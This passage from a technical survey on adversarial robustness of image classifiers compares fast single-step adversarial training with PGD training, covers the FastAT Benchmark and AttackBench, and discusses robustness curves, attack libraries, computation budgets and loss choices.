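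The gap also depends on the data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, GradAlign reached 42.1% at 8/255 and PGD-10 reached 52.1%. FGSM from a random start had already collapsed at that perturbation size.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion started their "PGD" training attacks from the original image, a method usually called BIM. They chose this after comparing two-step versions of both attacks. BIM with steps of ε/2 gave 48.4% robust accuracy. PGD gave 48.1% with steps of ε but only 45.1% with steps of ε/2, which are too short to cross the allowed range of perturbations from a random start. With a suitable step size for each, the two attacks therefore trained about equally robust networks. This is a small test on one dataset, but it compares the trained models directly, which the studies in the previous section did not do.

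### Catching the collapse during training

A collapse is easy to detect because it is complete. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues run five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images. If accuracy suddenly drops, they stop training and keep the parameters from before the drop.

The check takes almost no extra compute. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 391 batches of 128, so an epoch of FGSM training takes 782 passes and the check adds five or six. Accuracy measured on 128 images varies randomly by around four percentage points either way, which is small compared with a fall from 40% to zero.

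Stopping early leaves a usable model, but a less accurate one than PGD training produces. Plain FGSM training at 8/255, which Wong and colleagues stopped before it failed, gave 38.9% robust accuracy and 71.1% accuracy on unaltered images, both about 11 points below their PGD-7 network.

The same check would miss robust overfitting, a slower problem in which robustness keeps improving on the training images while it declines on new ones. In a longer run of N-FGSM, de Jorge and colleagues saw robust accuracy on test images fall from a peak of 48.5% to 36.6% at the end, with no collapse. PGD training has this problem too. Detecting it requires images that the network has not trained on, so it makes sense to run the PGD check on a batch of those as well as on training images.

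Published thresholds don't reliably predict when training will collapse, so developers still need to check for it. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training from a random start collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM didn't collapse and reached 20.6%. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse at the same budget, with plain FGSM collapsing and the random start reaching 16.5%. The network's design matters too. In their tests, an older design called VGG-16 didn't collapse under plain FGSM training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the 18-layer network does.

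### The FastAT Benchmark

Most papers on fast training compare a new method with older ones under settings that the new method's developers chose. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training in one code base and ran them under common rules:

- every method trains the same 18-layer network on a given dataset;
- training lasts 100 epochs, with the same optimiser, learning rate schedule, batch size and data augmentation;
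- no method may use extra or synthetic images;
- the final model is the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 10 steps of PGD on held-out images.

They measured accuracy on unaltered images and under PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack and another attack called CR. They also recorded training time and peak GPU memory. Every result is an average over three runs. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for some of the methods on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

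| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 44 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% | 30 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
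| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 |
| Free | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% | 33 |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on which PGD row is the baseline. The benchmark applies weight averaging to the fast methods, replacing the final parameters with a running average over the course of training. The plain PGD row appears to lack weight averaging, which raised PGD's score on CIFAR-10 by six points. The fair comparison is therefore with the first row, where PGD also uses it.

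The best all-round single-step method is LIET, which removes information about the correct label during training to prevent the collapse. Compared with the PGD result in that row, it scores 0.5 points lower on CIFAR-10, 0.3 lower on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 higher on Tiny-ImageNet, and it takes 33–40% of PGD's training time. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet differences are small enough to be chance. A single-step method can therefore come very close to PGD under equal conditions, though the older and simpler ones remain two or more points lower on CIFAR-10.

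An independent replication would be useful because Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET. They don't state the perturbation budget or the number of PGD steps used in training, and they give only one set of results for each dataset, so it isn't clear whether LIET would compare as well at larger budgets. The ranking also depends on the attack used for testing. Under 50 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, LIET leads by 1.8 points (55.97% to 54.17%), but under AutoAttack it trails.

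The rule for choosing checkpoints also hides collapses in robustness. Plain FGSM scores 37% here instead of zero, most likely because the benchmark keeps a model from before the collapse. Instability still shows up as variation between runs. A method called ELLE averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs, so at least one run must have failed badly. NuAT had the best single-step score on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain FGSM on the two harder datasets.

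Some methods save time by using more memory. FGSM-PGI, which builds its starting points from gradients saved earlier in training, needed 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, while PGD needed 4.6 GB.

### When a cheap attack is enough

PGD training is the safer choice if the developer has enough compute for it. Training a small network on CIFAR-10 this way takes an hour or two on one graphics processor. A developer who has to repeat a single-step run three times to get a stable result uses six units of compute, compared with eight for PGD training.

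When PGD takes too much compute, the choice of a faster attack should depend on the perturbation budget. FGSM from a random start is adequate at small budgets (up to about 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN), where Andriushchenko and Flammarion found almost no difference between the methods. Around 8/255, N-FGSM or LIET is a better choice, as is PGD-2 if the developer can use three units of compute instead of two. At this budget, the developer should expect to lose between half a point and several points of robust accuracy. At larger budgets, the gap widens and collapse becomes more likely, so a faster attack makes sense only for preliminary experiments.

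These thresholds come from a few datasets and mostly from one small network. For a new problem, a short trial of both PGD and the faster attack at the intended budget is a better guide than they are. At any budget, single-step training needs a multi-step PGD check after every epoch, and FGSM accuracy should not be used to judge whether the training has worked.

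## Comparing attacks across perturbation budgets

Most of the results so far give robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget, usually 8/255. The strongest attack at that budget may not be the strongest at 2/255 or 16/255, and which of two models is more robust can also depend on the budget. Researchers check for this by plotting robust accuracy against the budget as a robustness curve.

A badly chosen budget can also hide a real difference between attacks. In Brunner and colleagues' comparison, BIM and PGD both fooled the networks on nearly every image, and a smaller budget might have told them apart. If the budget is too small, though, attacks fail on almost every image and the results are again nearly equal.

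### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

FGSM, BIM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which look for the highest loss within a given ε:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the model misclassifying x + δ

DeepFool and C&W are of this kind. Their problem is harder in one respect, because a prediction is either right or wrong and so gives the attack no gradient to follow. C&W gets around this by minimising

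‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − z_j, 0)

where z_y is the model's score for the correct label and z_j is the highest score for any wrong one. The second term is positive while the model is right and zero once it is wrong. The constant c balances a small perturbation against causing an error, and the attack usually has to try several values of c, which adds to its cost.

Researchers usually report a success rate for a fixed-budget attack and a median perturbation size for a minimum-norm attack. These numbers can't be compared directly, but a robustness curve plots the results of both kinds of attack on the same chart.

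### Drawing and checking a curve

A minimum-norm attack needs only one run per image. Suppose it breaks five images with perturbations of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 levels, where 0 means that the model was wrong from the start. Robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget of 0, 60% at 2 levels, 40% at 4, 20% at 8, and 0% at 12 or more. The median perturbation, 3 levels, is the budget at which robust accuracy drops below 50%.

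One run of a fixed-budget attack gives only one point on the curve. With a budget of 8 levels, PGD will move many pixel values by the full 8 even if a change of 1 would have been enough, so the evaluator can learn little about smaller budgets from the size of the perturbation. The evaluator has to run the attack again with other values of ε.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that ranks attacks, does this with a separate search for each image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the search starts at one level. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that works, then repeatedly tries the midpoint. If an image breaks at 5 levels, the search tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5, 4.5, 4.75, 4.875 and 4.9375. These ten runs locate the threshold to within a sixteenth of a level.

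A correct robustness curve, which plots accuracy under attack against perturbation budget, never rises, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use any smaller perturbation. If an evaluator tests each budget separately and accuracy goes up, the attack has missed adversarial examples at the larger budget that it found at a smaller one. The evaluator can remove the rise by counting an image as misclassified at every budget above the smallest one at which the attack succeeded.

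Accuracy under attack must also fall to zero as the budget grows. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, an attacker can replace any image with any other. Unless the model gives every input the same label, some replacement will always be misclassified. If accuracy levels off at 20%, the attack is failing to find misclassified images that exist.

Cinà and colleagues apply this test by recording each attack's success rate with no limit on the size of the perturbation. A rate below 100% suggests a problem. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the Foolbox library's BB attack reached only 42.9%, even counting images that the networks misclassified without any attack. However, an attack can pass this test and still need far larger perturbations than necessary.

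### Defences that change places

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, used robustness curves to compare 16 models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. They count 15 attacks, including white-box attacks, attacks that transfer from another model, and attacks that use only the model's outputs. They left out PGD because it is so similar to BIM that the two often give much the same results.

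Dong and colleagues drew two kinds of curve for each attack and model. One plots accuracy against the perturbation budget ε, with the number of steps fixed. The other fixes the budget and plots accuracy against the number of steps or, for attacks that use only the model's outputs, the number of queries to the model. For the budget curves, they gave BIM 20 steps of 0.15ε. Because the step size grows with the budget, the attack can always move up to 3ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range.

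The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results under the ℓ∞ norm. The attack columns show accuracy at 8/255, and the last column shows the median size of the smallest BIM perturbation that caused an error.

| Model | Unaltered images | FGSM | BIM | Median under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.002 |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 0.030 |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 0.037 |
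| Convex | 66.3% | 36.6% | 34.3% | 0.016 |
| RSE | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 0.018 |
| ADP | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 0.008 |

Convex is a training method that comes with a proof of robustness at small budgets. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. ADP combines three networks and trains them to make diverse predictions.

Whether Convex or RSE looks more robust depends on the summary used. RSE has the larger median, but Convex is almost 11 points more accurate at 8/255 (about 0.031). RSE starts 20 points higher on unaltered images but loses accuracy faster as the perturbation budget grows, so its accuracy curve crosses below Convex's somewhere between 0.018 and 0.031.

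The ranking of TRADES and PGD training reverses twice as the perturbation budget grows. The PGD-trained network is 2.4 points more accurate on unaltered images. TRADES is ahead by 8.5 points at 8/255 and still ahead at 0.05, but Dong and colleagues found it behind at 0.15. The second reversal matters little to someone defending against changes of 8/255, because 0.15 is about 38/255, far beyond the budget used to train either network. It matters more if the defender doesn't know how large the attacker's changes will be.

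The number of attack steps can also reverse the ranking of two defences. Under FGSM, which takes one step, ADP matches the PGD-trained network, one of the best defences, at 56.0% accuracy and beats Convex by 19 points. Under BIM, which takes several steps, ADP falls to 12.2%, 22 points below Convex and 36 below the PGD-trained network.

Dong and colleagues treat a model that takes 100 steps to break as more resistant than one that takes ten, even if both end at zero accuracy. The extra steps describe how the model responds to one attack, but they don't make it more robust. The curve of accuracy against steps is more useful for checking the attack. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, more steps would probably lower it further.

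Some of the largest differences in accuracy came from how much access the attack had to the model. At 8/255, RSE kept 79.7% accuracy under NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, but only 23.5% under BIM. Noise in RSE's outputs makes the NES estimates unreliable. A robustness curve drawn with NES alone would therefore greatly overstate RSE's robustness at that budget, and plotting more budgets would not reveal the error.

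Despite these reversals, the networks trained with PGD or TRADES were the most robust CIFAR-10 models in the white-box tests. A PGD-trained network was also the most robust on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues found that this robustness carried over to ℓ2 attacks, although the networks were trained with ℓ∞ attacks.

### Rankings from 576 attacks

Attacks change places as well. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, looked for an attack that is best in general by taking well-known attacks apart and recombining the pieces. Each of their attacks makes a choice from six lists:

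- four loss functions, including one option that simply uses the model's score for the correct label;
- three ways of weighting the gradient to favour some input values;
- three norms;
- four optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into steps;
- a random start or none;
- a change of variables that keeps pixel values valid without clipping, or none.

That gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. In this scheme, BIM and PGD differ only in the random start.

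Sheatsley and colleagues compared each attack's curve with the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks reached at each budget. The smaller the area between the two curves, the better the attack. They also tried including computing time in the budget, by adding the time an attack takes, multiplied by a weight θ, to the size of the perturbation. They varied θ from 0, which ignores time, to 2.

No single attack was best at every budget. To see how far the rankings agreed between settings, Sheatsley and colleagues used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They found that:

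- rankings under one norm were a poor guide to rankings under another, especially between ℓ∞ and ℓ0 (which counts how many values change);
- under ℓ∞, the MNIST ranking held almost perfectly for pictures of clothing, and the ranking on one set of network traffic held for another;
- the CIFAR-10 ranking matched none of the other six datasets, which Sheatsley and colleagues attribute to its much larger number of input values;
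- counting time changed the ranking under ℓ0 and, more gradually, under ℓ2, but hardly at all under ℓ∞.

Adversarial training also changed the rankings. On MNIST under ℓ2, the ten best attacks against an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against a PGD-trained one. This is another reason to doubt the studies that chose a training attack by testing undefended models, because the model gains some robustness soon after adversarial training begins, and the best attack may then be different.

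The best loss can also depend on how the model was trained. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy beat the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss in 96% of paired comparisons on adversarially trained models, but in only about half on ordinary models. DLR is the gap between the score for the correct label and the highest wrong score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that an attack works especially well when it uses the same loss as the model's training.

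BIM did slightly better than PGD in one setting, MNIST under ℓ∞. It needed a budget of 0.28 to bring an ordinary model's accuracy below 1%, while PGD needed 0.29 and the best of the 192 ℓ∞ attacks needed 0.22. Ranks can make such a small difference look large when many attacks perform almost equally, and here BIM ranked 40th and PGD 49th.

The random start may explain the gap. It makes the perturbation larger before the first step, which is a disadvantage when the aim is to find a small one. At a fixed budget this is no disadvantage, because the attack may use the whole budget. Across all the settings with a clear result, a random start did better in 51 of 83 comparisons. But against adversarially trained malware detectors, attacks without a random start did better in 90% of the paired comparisons.

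Comparing attacks at one accuracy level can mislead as badly as comparing them at one budget. Under ℓ2 on MNIST, DeepFool and a similar attack called FAB cut accuracy steeply at very small budgets, but neither got it below 1%. Ranking attacks by the budget needed to get below 1% therefore assigned both an infinite budget and placed them 136th and 137th, although Sheatsley and colleagues describe them as clearly superior on the chart.

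### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench also compares areas, but it tests existing software and limits how much computation each attack may use. Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of about 20 attacks from six libraries and from the original researchers' code. They ran these implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, and report more than 800 configurations, though the runs they list add up to 650.

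Each attack may make at most 2,000 queries per image. Each forward or backward pass counts as one query, so the limit allows 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark counts the passes itself. Once an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish running but makes no further progress. The benchmark also saves the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, because many implementations return only the last perturbation.

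Under this limit, a minimum-norm attack can use all 1,000 steps for one search. A fixed-budget attack has to divide them among the ten values of ε in the search described above, which leaves about 100 steps for each.

For every image, the benchmark then takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found. Together, these perturbations give the curve of a hypothetical best attack, which is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Adding a better attack to the benchmark can lower this curve, which also lowers the other attacks' scores.

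The optimality score for attack i on one model is:

score = (ρ·ε₀ − Aᵢ) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best curve reaches zero, Aᵢ is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve. An attack that never succeeds at budgets up to ε₀ has Aᵢ = ρ·ε₀ and scores 0, while one that matches the best result on every image has Aᵢ = A* and scores 1.

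Consider a model with a clean accuracy of 0.90 and two attacks, A and B:

| Budget | Attack A | Attack B | Best of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If straight lines join the points, the area under A's curve is 1.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.0, where each term is the width of an interval times the average accuracy across it. The area for B is 1.5 + 0.85 + 0.5 = 2.85, and for the best curve it is 1.35 + 0.65 + 0.4 = 2.4. An attack that never succeeded would leave 0.90 × 8 = 7.2. The scores are:

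- A: (7.2 − 3.0) / (7.2 − 2.4) = 0.875
- B: (7.2 − 2.85) / (7.2 − 2.4) = 0.906

Attack B wins the comparison, although attack A lowers accuracy by ten percentage points more at a budget of 2. The best curve lies below both attacks' curves at that budget because no single attack breaks every image that can be broken.

B's win also depends on where the range ends. If the comparison stopped at a budget of 4, the areas would be 2.2 for A, 2.35 for B and 2.0 for the best curve, and A would score 0.875 to B's 0.781. AttackBench ends the range where the best curve reaches zero, so a few very robust images can stretch it far beyond any budget of practical interest. For example, its ℓ∞ curves for a CIFAR-10 network from Wang, Pang and colleagues' work on generated training images run to about 0.25, eight times the usual budget of 8/255.

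The overall ranking averages each attack's scores across the networks, which can hide a very low score on one of them. Under ℓ∞, the AdvLib library's version of FAB scored between 96.6% and 98.4% on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks, but 0.6% on the fifth, whose defence masks its gradients. With no limit on the perturbation, it broke 99.9% of the images on that network. It therefore passed the test of reducing accuracy to zero or nearly zero, but its perturbations were far larger than other attacks needed.

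Some of the published scores don't fit the formula. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, Torchattacks' version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, and it didn't cause the network to misclassify any image it had previously classified correctly. Its score should be zero, but the table lists 66%. The same software worked properly when it attacked one image at a time, so the fault seems to be in how it handled batches. The error doesn't affect the leading attacks, but it is a reason to read the success rate and the number of passes alongside the score.

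### The best attacks for each norm

The table shows the highest average scores on each dataset. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Score | Best on ImageNet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero | 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | Auto-PGD | 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and Auto-PGD | 92.9% | DDN | 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD | 97.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD | 99.2% |

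The minimum-norm attacks here are σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN. Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack, but it competes with them once the benchmark adds a search over ε. Its targeted version aims at several wrong labels, as multi-targeted PGD does. Cinà and colleagues note that none of the leading attacks keeps a fixed step size, and that almost all of them rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length.

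No attack averaged 100%, even across a handful of networks. An evaluator who can run several attacks should therefore combine their results image by image, as in the best curve.

### Where BIM and PGD rank

BIM came third and PGD fourth under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. The table compares BIM with all the versions of PGD, using averages of the published scores for the five networks.

| Attack | Library | Average score |
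|---|---|---|
| Targeted Auto-PGD | Original code | 97.6% |
| Auto-PGD | Original code | 97.5% |
| BIM | Foolbox | 94.6% |
| PGD | AdvLib | 93.2% |
| PGD | Foolbox | 91.2% |
| PGD | Torchattacks | 89.4% |
| PGD | DeepRobust | 89.1% |
| PGD | ART | 88.2% |
| FGSM | Five libraries | 62.9% |

BIM leads the best version of PGD by 1.4 points, but the versions of PGD differ from one another by five, so the choice of software matters more here than the choice between BIM and PGD. Even within Foolbox, where BIM leads by 3.4 points, BIM takes larger steps than PGD as well as lacking the random start, because Cinà and colleagues used each library's default settings.

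On ImageNet, BIM came fourth under ℓ∞ with 98.0% and third under ℓ2 with 97.3%. PGD was not in the top five for either norm. The top scores are so close that the rankings are weak evidence of a real difference.

BIM was no more efficient than PGD in the benchmark. Foolbox's versions of the two attacks used nearly the same number of passes, about 1,000 forward and 990 backward. On the network from Wang, Pang and colleagues, BIM took 451.0 seconds and PGD 450.4, though BIM was about 5% faster on the undefended network.

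BIM and PGD took nearly the same time, 10.2 and 10.0 seconds, when Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks on one image at a time. The summary of the results lists 692 seconds for BIM and 282 for PGD, but those times come from different networks and different libraries. The PGD result came from AdvLib, the only library in the benchmark that lets each image in a batch have its own ε, which makes the search over budgets much faster.

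### The same attack in different libraries

The differences between libraries are much larger under the ℓ2 norm. These are average scores for the five CIFAR-10 networks, with a dash where the benchmark has no result.

| Library | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | 88.3% | 79.7% |
| Torchattacks | – | 83.0% |
| ART | 22.6% | 82.4% |
| DeepRobust | – | 58.7% |
| AdvLib | – | 54.7% |

PGD outperforms BIM by 60 points in ART but trails it by almost nine in Foolbox. The random start can't be the main cause of either gap. AdvLib's PGD is the best version under ℓ∞ but the worst under ℓ2, so a library that does well for one norm may be a poor choice for another.

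Cinà and colleagues traced one such gap to the number of random starts. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% under ℓ1 in its original code, which uses one start, but 26% in ART, which uses five by default. The extra runs used up the query limit before the search could reach the smaller perturbation budgets. With unlimited queries, they would have been harmless or even helpful, so the low score reflects the combination of ART's default and the benchmark's query limit.

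On ImageNet under ℓ∞, Auto-PGD scored 97% in AdvLib and 39.1% in the original code, possibly because AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original code used cross-entropy. Sheatsley and colleagues found the opposite on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, where cross-entropy was better. The original code also did as well as AdvLib's on CIFAR-10, so the loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

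Other problems were programming errors. Torchattacks' DeepFool, for example, could fail on a batch because it looked up a label that didn't exist. A crash is easier to notice than an attack that runs normally but finds poor perturbations, because the weak attack makes the model look more robust, which is the result a developer hopes to see. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises checking an implementation before relying on it, particularly where safety or regulation is at stake. A simple check is to run two libraries' versions of the attack on the same images with the same settings, and investigate if the results differ.

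### Why a high score doesn't identify the best training attack

An attack gets a high optimality score by finding small perturbations, whereas adversarial training needs a perturbation with a high loss at one chosen budget. Suppose attack A breaks an image at 1.9 levels and attack B breaks it at 2.1, so A gets the better score for that image. If training allows 8 levels, both attacks can easily cause an error, and the better attack for training is the one that reaches the higher loss within those 8 levels. B might reach a loss of 5 and A only 3, but the optimality score would not reflect that difference.

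Minimum-norm attacks aim for the model's decision boundary, where the correct label is roughly tied with a wrong one. If those two labels share nearly all the probability, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.69, however large the budget. An attack could score 100% on AttackBench while producing only examples like this. These examples might still be useful early in training, when friendly adversarial training also prefers mild examples, but the score doesn't show whether they are.

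The score is also a poor substitute for robust accuracy when a developer claims robustness at a stated budget. In the example with attacks A and B, someone testing a claim about a budget of 2 should use A despite its lower score, and preferably B as well.

AttackBench ranks attacks after far more computation than they get in adversarial training. A fixed-budget attack gets about 100 steps at each value of ε, while PGD training usually uses seven or ten. An attack that takes small steps could rank near the top after 100 steps but still be well short of the maximum perturbation after ten.

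## How much computation an attack needs

Almost all of an attack's computation goes into gradients, so the simplest way to measure it is to count the gradients the attack computes for each image. For PGD, this is the number of steps multiplied by the number of random starts. FGSM computes one gradient, while PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts computes 2,000.

Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network using several different amounts of computation, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The network classified 98.8% of the 10,000 unaltered test images correctly. The last column of the table shows the number of extra gradients per extra error, compared with the row above, or with no attack for FGSM in the first row.

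| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy | Extra gradients per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% | 31 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% | 1,600 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% | 4,300 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% | 50,000 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% | 109,000 |

The strongest attack lowers accuracy by 3.9 points more than a single 40-step run, but takes 50 times the computation. The extra computation can be worthwhile in a test, because a tester who used only the single run would wrongly count 390 images as robust. In training, 2,000 gradients per image in every epoch would be far too many, and Mądry and colleagues used a single 40-step run.

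An evaluator who can compute only a fixed number of gradients has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones. On robust CIFAR-10 networks, longer runs seem to work better. In Chiang and colleagues' results, given earlier, one run of 100 steps did almost as well as ten runs of 20, with half the gradients. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* compared ways of splitting 100 steps. One run reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 67.72%, and five shorter runs reduced it to 68.18%.

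Adding more full-length runs, or restarts, also helped little. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), attacked 15 robust CIFAR-10 networks with one 100-step run and then with five. The extra runs lowered robust accuracy by 0.1 points on average and by at most 0.2. Restarts matter more on some other models. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that they can raise an attack's success rate by 10% or more.

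### Queries and running time

To compare PGD with an attack that computes no gradients, such as Square Attack, we have to count queries (forward or backward passes) instead of gradients. Each gradient takes two queries, one forward pass and one backward pass, so a 40-step run of PGD takes 80, plus one more to check the model's prediction for the final image.

The number of iterations can greatly understate how much computation an attack needs. An attack that takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels computes 900 gradients, though a paper may list it as a 100-step attack. Against a model with random components, a single step may also need several gradients. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes how Auto-PGD can average over several passes to get a stable estimate. With ten passes per step, 100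 steps would take as much computation as 1,000 single-pass steps.

Running time includes all of this, but it also depends on the model, software and hardware. On the same GPU, Al-Najjar and Jelasity's 100-step attack took 276 seconds on one CIFAR-10 network and 1,374 seconds on a larger one, although it used the same number of gradients per image.

A useful description of an attack's computation gives the settings as well as the total, such as "PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 and 20 random starts, 800 gradients per image". The running time is also useful if the evaluator names the model, the batch size and the GPU.

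### What "BIM is highly efficient" can mean

BIM is efficient compared with FGSM because it finds more errors, as Dong and colleagues' results showed, and needs only a few more gradients. The original rule for the number of steps sets five steps for a budget of 4 levels and 20 for a budget of 16. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives the same rule.

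PGD has the same advantage over FGSM, and BIM needs no less computation than PGD for the same number of steps. The two attacks also reduce accuracy to nearly the same level with equal computation. Antoniou and colleagues started their single runs from the original image, so these runs count as BIM under the usual definition. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), attacked the same TRADES-trained CIFAR-10 network from random starts. Both teams used 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.031. The table gives robust accuracy for three losses: cross-entropy; the margin loss, which is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class; and DLR, which rescales that margin.

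| Loss | Original image (BIM) | Random start (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.47% | 55.46% |
| Margin | 54.21% | 54.23% |
| DLR | 54.39% | 54.39% |

The largest difference is two images in 10,000. (Yu and Xu's table names another defence in its caption, but its last row matches their TRADES results exactly.) The comparison combines two separate experiments, and the step sizes may differ, but any advantage on either side is probably small. Sheatsley and colleagues found similarly small differences on an undefended MNIST model, as did AttackBench in running time within one library.

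BIM can appear stronger than PGD when the attacks run for too few steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines a defence made of several networks trained to be diverse. In the defence's original evaluation, BIM tended to beat PGD, which the paper calls odd because the two attacks differ only in their starting point. Both took ten steps of ε/10, and according to the paper, probably neither had converged. Ten such steps are just enough for BIM to reach the edge of the budget, but too few for PGD to get there if it starts near the opposite edge.

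Step size can have a larger effect than the choice between BIM and PGD. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) compared attacks labeled BIM and PGD that both took 20 steps, starting from the original image. Accuracy on an undefended eight-layer network was 31.3% under BIM and 27.1% under PGD. The stated difference was the step size, ε/20 for BIM and ε/10 for PGD, although the two also ran on different software. On a deeper network, doubling PGD's steps to 40 and halving their size lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, which was within the margin of error.

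Other comparisons give PGD more computation. Wang and colleagues define PGD as BIM with more iterations. They settled on 50 iterations for BIM and used that number as the starting point for PGD. They concluded that PGD succeeds more often and produces adversarial examples faster. The extra iterations could explain a higher success rate, but they should make each example slower to produce.

### Random step sizes

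An attack can become stronger without computing more gradients if it makes better use of each one. For example, WITCHcraft, Chiang and colleagues' version of PGD, uses random step sizes between zero and twice a chosen average.

On Mądry's published MNIST network, 100 steps of WITCHcraft left 91.68% accuracy, compared with 92.52% for PGD. PGD with 500 steps left 91.91%, so WITCHcraft caused more errors with a fifth of the gradients. Chiang and colleagues also tried a range of average step sizes with 40-step attacks, and every WITCHcraft result on this network was better than every PGD result, so the advantage did not depend on a poorly chosen step size for PGD.

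The benefit was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where tuning the fixed step size also improved PGD.

### Choosing a better loss

Changing the loss often helps more than changing the steps. Cross-entropy lowers the score of the correct label and raises the scores of all the wrong ones, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a model gives cat, the correct label, a probability of 0.5, dog 0.3 and fox 0.2. The gradient of the loss is then:

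−0.5·∇z_cat + 0.3·∇z_dog + 0.2·∇z_fox

If the changes that make the image look more like a dog also make it look less like a fox, the last two terms partly cancel. The gradient of the margin loss is −∇z_cat + ∇z_dog, which has no fox term, so the attack pushes only toward the most likely error, dog.

The margin loss usually gives a stronger attack than cross-entropy, but not always. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Antoniou and colleagues attacked, accuracy was 56.00% with cross-entropy and 51.88% with the margin loss. On another, cross-entropy was stronger, with accuracy at 46.28% compared with 47.44% for the margin loss. An evaluator who uses only one loss can't know in advance whether it will be the stronger one for a given network.

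Cross-entropy can also fail because of rounding. When the model is right, the probability of the most likely wrong label is proportional to e^(−Δ), where Δ is the gap between the model's highest and second-highest scores. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, e^(−Δ) rounds to zero once Δ exceeds about 103. The correct label's probability is then exactly 1, the gradient is exactly zero, and the attack stays at its starting point.

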